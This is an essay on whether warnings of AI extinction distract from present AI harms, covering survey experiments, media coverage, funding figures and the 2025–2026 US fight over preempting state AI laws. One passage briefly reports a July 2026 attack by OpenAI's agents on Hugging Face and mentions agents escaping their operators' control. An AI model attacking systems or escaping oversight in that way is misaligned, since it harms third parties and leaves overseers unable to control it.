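| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

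Only one of the seven effects is negative, but it is the largest on the ten-point scale and narrowly misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold. The third study found no such drop. Its P value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so a drop of 0.42 is very unlikely among the people it tested. But they were all American, and half of the second study's participants were British. The third study also had people rate every statement, whereas the second gave them one from each category. The headlines could still have made British readers take immediate harms a little less seriously.

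Ratings also can't show a trade-off very well, because a participant can give every risk a 9. In the first study, ratings of both kinds of risk rose, but existential risk started lower and rose more, so the other kind's share of the combined rating fell even though its own rating rose.

In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. This holds for their ratings of capability and likelihood, but they rated the impact of the two about equally, so the difference in worry may mostly reflect a belief that present harms are more probable. The release calls the study the first to provide systematic data on the question, but Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which reading about AI safety concerns increased people's support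 for addressing problems in AI ethics.

Both experiments measured what individuals thought after brief exposure. They did not measure changes in what people get to read, such as when an editor drops a story about welfare software to make room for one about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

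People can also worry about AI without thinking it matters much compared with other problems. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2026 that only about half a per cent of Gallup's respondents name AI or advancing technology as the most important problem, or about 5 people in a sample of 1,000. Suppose 3 of them care about safety and 2 about ethics. Ethics would have 5 supporters if it won over all 3 from safety, but 8 if the total rose to 20 and it kept its 40 per cent share. Both communities therefore have more to gain by winning over the rest of the public than by winning over each other's supporters.

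Present harms have an advantage in getting the public to act as well as worry. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100.

### Searches and grants after the 2023 warnings

In a 2023 analysis, which Häggström and Swoboda et al. both cite, Grunewald looked for evidence of distraction outside the laboratory. He works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. He examined what happened to AI ethics after that spring's pause letter and extinction statement, using new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, as well as a comparison with environmentalism. He considered each line of evidence weak by itself.

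Searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figure normally varies) higher after the warnings than in the months before them, and ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Interest in AI as a whole was also growing, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate its effect on searches from the effect of interest in existential risk. For most topics, he could not distinguish the second effect from zero. But a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic.

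In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year over the same period. These figures are evidence against the claim that funding for AI ethics was falling, but they don't show whether its share of funding fell. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on the increases before the spring of 2023.

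More recent figures on the same indicators are patchy. Ethics funding has grown much further since 2023, as described below. The evidence on policy is mixed, since Britain's AI institute stopped working on bias in 2025. A new analysis of the searches would be useful for September 2026, when warnings of extinction reached far more people than in 2023.

### The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation

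Narayanan and Kapoor think the news media give more coverage to the risk of extinction than to dangers with better evidence. They say that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face got only a few headlines when it came to light, orders of magnitude less coverage than Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. They argue that this is because hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, while the thought of extinction is visceral.

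Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate is plausible but unmeasured, since they give no count of articles. The nearest figures are views of social media posts. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's total later passed 170 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. These figures compare resignations with each other, so they don't show how much less attention the attack received.

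Even a precise count would show only that a frightening prediction got more attention than a documented incident in the same field. It would not show AI safety taking attention from AI ethics, because agents that escape their operators' control are a central concern of AI safety. Coxon also cannot have drawn attention away from the first reports of the attack, since he resigned weeks after them.

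Bode's complaint in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) is closer to the one from AI ethics. Bode agrees that hasty adoption of AI could kill people on a large scale, but says the September news was about doomsday instead. This is a claim about the share of coverage each subject received. Counting stories on biased hiring or faulty welfare software in the weeks before and after 8 September could test whether the amount of coverage of present harms also fell.

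At least one ethics organisation still received press coverage after the surge. AI Now Institute's *Press* lists six mentions between 27 October and 10 November 2026, in outlets including NPR, TechCrunch and *WIRED*. In the *WIRED* article, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from what she considers unsubstantiated claims about extinction. The list doesn't show whether the institute would have had more mentions without the surge, but the extinction debate itself gave Khlaaf an opportunity to present her criticism in *WIRED*.

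Lichtenberg's explanation for Coxon's reach suggests that concern about present harms can also draw attention to catastrophic ones. Public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them quickly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices, so Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry. There was no such backlash to help Geoffrey Hinton when he left Google in 2023.

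Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not the evidence improves. The AI newsletter Interconnects puts it more simply as "fear sells". A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 170 million views are no evidence that Coxon is right, nor good evidence that he is wrong.

Public attention also depends partly on who pays for publicity. Pirate Wires reported, according to Asianet Newsable, that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, helped arrange Coxon's media appearances. The firm's clients have reportedly included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, so this kind of help is available to both sides. The report did not dispute Coxon's warnings.

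Outside funding can also make a message less credible. Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026), a hostile conservative commentary, criticises *TIME* for not disclosing that two of its reporters had ties to the Tarbell Center, a journalism fellowship programme linked to effective altruism. Townhall concedes that the ties do not make the concerns unfounded, but uses them to cast doubt on the coverage.

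### Policymakers' time

A summit's agenda has limited space. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, defend this choice on the grounds that international meetings suit global problems, and they say that climate summits similarly put warming ahead of habitat loss. This justification is reasonable, but ethics still got one of the four sessions on risk. However, Britain might not have held an AI summit at all without the fear of catastrophe.

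Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions, leads companies to steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The argument assumes that these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

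They find the argument weak on most of these points. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers.

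These examples refute the claim that lawmakers ignored present harms, but they do not show that lawmakers spent as much time on those harms as they would have without the warnings of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless against existential risk.

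Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published their study, and he thought the distraction had not appeared in policy either. He believed the ethics and safety coalitions had benefited from each other since the Biden order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and both sides lost what they had gained from it.

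*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it describes are cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Policymakers could focus on these risks without addressing biased hiring.

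Politicians responded to Coxon's warning within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Such statements take up little legislative time, but bills that follow could crowd out bills on present harms.

### Who pays for each field

Leclerc's *Closing the Gap* gives figures for both fields, though its totals have some problems. Leclerc estimates external funding for AI safety at roughly $110–130 million worldwide in 2024. He attributes about 60 per cent of this to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. But he also puts the foundation's contribution at $50–63 million, or 38 to 57 per cent of his total. He expected its AI safety grants to exceed $130 million in 2025, more than double the previous year's.

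Leclerc ranks the Survival and Flourishing Fund second. The fund, backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has given about $152 million since 2019, or somewhat over $20 million a year. The Long-Term Future Fund also makes safety grants, but about half its money comes from Open Philanthropy, so adding their totals would count some money twice. Leclerc does not list the Future of Life Institute among the main funders. It is hard to classify because it both makes grants and runs its own campaigns.

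AI ethics has traditionally relied on smaller sums from universities, governments and foundations. DAIR, for example, started with $3.7 million. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a joint programme that will spend $500 million over five years.

Leclerc describes this as about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety, but he is comparing five years of funding with one. The programme also covers a wide range of areas, including democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. A grant to study automated firing would clearly support AI ethics, but one for an exhibition of AI-generated art might not. The foundations' individual commitments are not public, so the third row below uses an assumed share of two-fifths for AI ethics.

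| What counts | Humanity AI | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced totals | $500m over five years | $130m in one year | Ethics, by 3.8 times |
| Spending per year | $100m | $130m | Safety, by 1.3 times |
| Per year, two-fifths of Humanity AI | $40m | $130m | Safety, by 3.3 times |

Classification alone can therefore reverse the gap. The table also leaves out most other funding. Universities and public research agencies would add to the ethics total, and safety teams inside AI companies would add to the safety total, though the companies do not publish how much they spend on them. Anyone who claims that one field is better funded should say which of these sources they include.

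Major donors in both fields have announced larger sums, so the evidence does not support a claim that AI ethics has less money than before, though its share may have fallen. The size of the funding gap between the two fields is less clear than the direction of change.

With these donors, the two fields are also less likely to compete directly for private money. Moskovitz and Tallinn would probably not have funded DAIR if AI safety had never existed, and the MacArthur Foundation would probably not have funded research on deceptive models if AI ethics had never existed. The fields compete more directly for public research grants, where one agency may judge proposals from both, so any money that safety has taken from ethics is more likely to be found there.

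### Whether separate funders reward disagreement

Separate funders could still keep the communities apart. Leclerc argues that each side's criticism of the other also works as a fundraising pitch. An ethics researcher who calls extinction a distraction gives a progressive foundation a reason to fund her next project. A safety researcher who calls ethics work technically vague shows a safety funder that he values the rigour it pays for. Both may believe what they say. The division can persist simply because funders keep choosing applicants whose arguments match their own priorities.

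Work that combines AI ethics and AI safety may struggle to find funding. Leclerc imagines a researcher who wants to use interpretability methods to study how a language model represents race. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals listed 21 research directions, and in his view none of them fits a project about racial justice. Humanity AI's reviewers might like the subject but be unable to judge the method. The researcher could hide from each funder the half of the project that doesn't fit, or drop one half and apply for an ordinary grant.

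Leclerc also discusses a real case, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues showing that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. He says ethics researchers cited it as proof that safety work is for show, while safety researchers cited it as a reason to build better benchmarks, and that no joint programme followed. But he does not count the citations, and the two fields could have read the paper differently even if they shared a funder.

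The mechanism is therefore plausible, but its effect has not been measured. Researchers who already think the other field is misguided may seek out funders who agree with them, in which case the funding would not be the cause of the disagreement. One test would be to track organisations that change their main funder. If funders reward disagreement, a group should criticise the other field more after it moves from a mixed source of funding to a partisan one, and less after the reverse move. Rejected grant applications would be even more useful, if foundations let researchers read them, because they would show whether proposals that combine the fields fail more often than equally good proposals that do not.

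The funders are also less separate than Leclerc suggests. The Omidyar Network co-chairs Humanity AI and sits with the Future of Life Institute on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition. A group that wanted Omidyar's support would have little reason to attack the institute.

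## Whether an alliance survives a separate offer to one partner

Partners who share donors can still split if a legislator offers one of them most of what it wants. In the United States, the obvious offer to AI safety groups is a federal law on catastrophic risk that also preempts state AI laws. States have written many of the existing rules on present harms, so the deal would hurt the partners who work on those harms. Republicans in Congress have pushed for preemption since 2025, and in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat proposed roughly this exchange.

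### Why opposition is easier to share

Suppose a state has three AI laws: one on chatbots for children, one on automated firing and one on dangerous models. A parents' group, a union and a safety group each care about one of them. If Congress proposes to suspend all three, each group has its own reason to object, and they can oppose the proposal together without approving of each other's laws.

A replacement has to leave every partner better off than the state laws do. A federal bill that set strict rules on dangerous models but suspended the other two laws would help the safety group and hurt its allies. Drafters could add clauses on children and firing, but each addition would bring new opponents, as with the combined audit law. The partners would also have to settle questions they could ignore before, such as who enforces the rules and which clause to drop first. A lopsided vote against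 a measure is therefore poor evidence of support for any alternative.

### The fight over the 2025 moratorium

On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws as part of a budget bill. Civil rights and consumer groups objected in a letter, NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), that states had begun to protect people from AI in hiring, housing, healthcare, policing and financial services. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also objected. Its *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who warned of damage to transparency requirements, online rules for young people and protections for artists. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*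 reports that 260 state lawmakers, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, also wrote to Congress.

People who worried mainly about catastrophe had a more conditional objection. An appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Urgent Americans call your senators and tell them you oppose*, conceded that stopping states from regulating AI "might be okay" if Congress could be trusted to regulate it instead. Some people on the safety side were therefore open from the start to giving up state regulation in exchange for federal regulation.

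The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. The 99 cannot all have opposed preemption, since Senator Ted Cruz had led the effort to pass the moratorium and Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed preemption again the following March. In November 2025, President Trump and House majority leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. A news report that Tech Oversight (2025) reproduced called this a "really big lift", because it needed votes from some of the members who had stopped the first attempt. Scalise gave up in December. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credits state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers for the outcome.

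Even then, some of these groups wanted Congress to act. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes Public Citizen's demand for national protections as a "regulatory floor", which would leave states free to go further. In exchange, the safety side wanted federal rules on dangerous models, whereas Public Citizen wanted federal rules that did not displace stronger state ones.

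### Offers to different partners

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The order offered the alliance nothing, but the next proposals did offer something. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a White House framework of 20 March and a bill from Blackburn that combined preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. Its supporters spoke of "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". This was an offer to parents, artists and social conservatives, and the slogan did not mention AI safety groups.

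Leicht had already proposed a deal between the safety groups and the "tech right", the technology investors and officials around Trump who want AI to spread quickly. His late 2025 essay *The Devil You Know* builds on Dean Ball's proposal to exchange federal preemption for regulation of the most advanced models.

Leicht argues that the tech right is weaker than it looks. It gives Trump expertise, money and business contacts, but few voters, so it wins mainly on matters that voters ignore. As more people worry about jobs and children, it will have to fight populists in its own party, and it can't sustain a fight with safety advocates at the same time. He thinks the tech right attacks safety advocates now partly because doing so carries little risk, since no Republican senator belongs to their movement.

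Leicht argues that safety advocates, in turn, should not want to destroy the tech right, because he expects populists with a poor grasp of the technology to replace it. These populists might slow useful adoption and push risky development into secrecy. He acknowledges that safety advocates fear betrayal and says the tech right would have to stop its attacks first.

This explains why two elites might gain from a bargain, but it does much less to explain who would vote for it. Most people in the alliance that defeated the moratorium were outside the proposed deal and would have lost state protections without getting anything in return.

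### What the June draft offered

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies that have trained the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year would have to publish safety plans, disclose risk assessments before each release and admit licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous action.

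In return, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop models. They would keep their laws on how people use AI and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named two California laws that would no longer apply: one requires summaries of training data, and parts of the other require watermarks. Federal rules would replace the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois.

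The AFL-CIO refused the offer. Its president, Liz Shuler, said she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but that tying states' hands was "not acceptable", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Two weeks later, more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU and the Consumer Federation of America, asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *Unions, Consumer Advocates & Civil Society Groups Warn that Obernolte-Trahan Bill Would*.

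Safety groups were more divided. ARI opposed the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its bipartisanship, according to ArcaMax. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Some safety advocates could therefore reject the offer on safety grounds, even if they felt no loyalty to unions or parents.

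The opponents' warnings about children and civil rights went further than the draft's wording. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the draft explicitly preserved general laws and state authority over what happens once a model is deployed. The danger was in how courts would separate development from deployment. If a state required companies to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm before releasing it to children, a parent would call this a child protection law, but a company could argue that it regulates development. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers predicted that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), which was a reasonable forecast about litigation.

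### The campaign against Lori Trahan

ARI had started to oppose Trahan's bill before anyone outside the negotiations could read it. In mid-May it launched a petition in Massachusetts with Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress, the youth group Design It For Us and a local chapter of the progressive network Indivisible. In *Voters Warn Trahan*, MacKenzie quotes each partner's reasons. Demand Progress cited chatbots that have sexual conversations with children or explain how to carry out a mass shooting. Indivisible feared deepfakes, data breaches and election interference. Encode mentioned children, families and workers. Public Citizen expected modest federal rules to become outdated while states could no longer respond.

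On 1 June, three days before the draft appeared, ARI announced two advertisements, "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights". They belong to the campaign that Leicht criticises in *The Flood* for linking preemption to violence and leaving out the safety merits. Leicht says one advertisement ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Carson gives ARI's account of the campaign's purpose in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* (MacKenzie), saying it was about "mobilizing a broad coalition of constituents in support of guardrails on AI". He adds that Trahan could pass federal safeguards in many ways without removing state protections for children, civil rights and privacy.

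The advertisements' failure to address the audit clauses is partly excusable, because the clauses had not yet been published. But ARI's statement on the day of publication did not address them either. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie says artists, civil rights and children were at stake, and Carson objects that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. Leicht's description therefore fits ARI's public case. It doesn't show that ARI had stopped caring about catastrophe, since advertisers choose arguments that will move voters, and allies with standing on children's safety made this argument more persuasive.

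Leicht infers that ARI and its allies made two tactical decisions. They believed that time was on their side, so a bad deal now would prevent a better one later. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that beat the moratorium, most of whose members would never accept preemption in return for narrow safety rules. He calls both choices reasonable, and admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. His main worry is that other legislators who care about dangerous models but disagree with the unions may conclude that proposing a compromise will bring a hostile advertising campaign against them.

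### An example with three partners

In an invented example, three groups hold out together for a law worth 10 to each. They have a 40 per cent chance of getting it, so holding out is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to each. A legislator then offers one group a smaller law that is certain to pass and is worth 6 to that group alone, so the group does better by accepting. If it leaves, the other two have only a 20 per cent chance of getting their law, and holding out is then worth 2 to each.

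The group leaves because the deal gives it 6 and staying gives it 4. The total for all three groups falls from 12 to 10 (6 + 2 + 2), because the other two lose 4 between them while the group that leaves gains 2.

The other two could have prevented this. Each loses 2 if the group leaves, so each would be better off giving up anything less than 2 to keep the group in. Suppose each changes the joint bill in the group's favour and expects to lose 1.1 by doing so.

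| | Hold out | One leaves | Hold out with concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the offer | 4 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Each other group | 4 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 12 |

All three now do better than if the group had left. But the concessions written into the joint bill must be larger than their expected value, because they count only if it passes. At a 40 per cent chance of passage, a concession with an expected value of 1.1 requires clauses worth 2.75 in the finished law. The enacted bill would be worth 15.5 to the group with the offer and 7.25 to each of the others. The other two would rationally give up at most 2 each in expected value, so they can outbid a guaranteed offer only if it is worth less than 8.

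Several assumptions drive this result:

- A clause is worth as much to the group that receives it as to the group that gives it up. If a union drops its demand for bargaining rights, a safety group may gain nothing except a shorter bill.
- The groups keep their promises. A safety group's allies might still drop the audit clause once the bill got into trouble.
- Each group cares only about the average result. A cautious one would take a certain 6 over a gamble worth slightly more.
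- The departure hurts the others. If their chance stayed at 40 per cent, the total would rise to 14 and nobody would have reason to complain.
- The offer is certain. If it has a probability q of becoming law and is otherwise worth nothing, the group should leave only if 6q is more than 4, which requires a chance better than two in three.

The last assumption fits the June draft worst. If Leicht is right that the draft was unlikely to pass, a safety group gave up little by refusing it, even if the group considered the terms good. The example also treats a law this year as no better than the same law in three years, which someone who expects dangerous systems soon would dispute.

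### How the offer changed

On 23 July Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said they had spent seven weeks on feedback to the draft. In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of another version. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the July bill's preemption clause and describes Trahan's outline.

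| Version | What states would lose | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws specifically on how companies develop models, for three years | General laws, rules on deployed systems |
| July bill | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, state purchasing rules |
| November outline | Laws weaker than the federal ones | Any more protective law |

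The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Several safety organisations welcomed the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, although he considers passage a "pretty heavy lift". Leicht thought the bill was worth pursuing. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

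Encode, which had joined the May petition, was among them. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said that important issues remained. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less supportive. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, it welcomed some changes but objected to the preemption clause and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. The supporters quoted by Trahan's office included none of the unions or consumer groups named in June's announcement.

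These revisions support ARI's bet that the terms would improve. They also count against Leicht's fear that the advertisements would discourage compromise, at least for Trahan, who came back within two months with a bill that Leicht endorsed. Nobody can tell how many other legislators the campaign deterred. The election probably explains the November change better than anything ARI did, since Trahan no longer needed Republican votes to get a bill through the House.

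Trahan may still need Republicans in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans, so a bill that needs 60 votes requires four Republicans, and then Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. It also cites a report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. A version that keeps the support of unions and parents may be worth more to the alliance but less likely to pass.

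Waiting has drawbacks at state level too. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), removed many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots, a child protection plan. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The bill was a replacement that served two partners at once, and its defeat shows how little that helps against a determined opponent.

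At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia said states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, wanted one standard that companies could follow everywhere. A federal minimum that states could exceed would not give him that. Someone would also have to decide which laws are "more protective" if, for example, a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but fewer audits.

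### Priorities, tactics and the strength of the test

The AFL-CIO and the safety groups that praised the July bill disagreed because they had different priorities. Shuler welcomed rules on dangerous AI but refused the June exchange because she wanted to protect the states' power to keep workers safe. Stricter audits would not have changed her answer, though a federal minimum that states could exceed might have.

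Leicht and ARI disagree mainly about tactics. Both want federal rules for the most advanced models, but they differ on whether to wait for better terms and whether to fight the legislators who offer worse ones. The difference between Encode and ARI in July also looks tactical. Both saw improvement and wanted more, but Encode allowed the sponsor to use its praise while ARI led the public objections. Encode may also mind the narrower preemption less, which would make this partly a difference in priorities.

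The alliance survived two separate offers in 2026, in that its main campaigners kept opposing preemption together. After Blackburn's March proposal, youth groups still campaigned against preemption in May and June. The June draft offered safety groups audits, penalties and a funded federal office, but ARI stayed with the unions and consumer groups. The July bill weakened the alliance, but it also restored some of what the other partners stood to lose, so Encode's qualified praise is weak evidence that it deserted them.

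None of these offers was close to certain, so safety groups gave up little by staying loyal to their partners. Trahan's floor would not test that loyalty, because safety groups could accept it without their partners losing any stronger state law. A hard test would be a bill that had the votes to pass, set strict rules on dangerous models and preempted stronger state laws on present harms. By early December 2026, no safety group had had to choose between such a bill and its partners.
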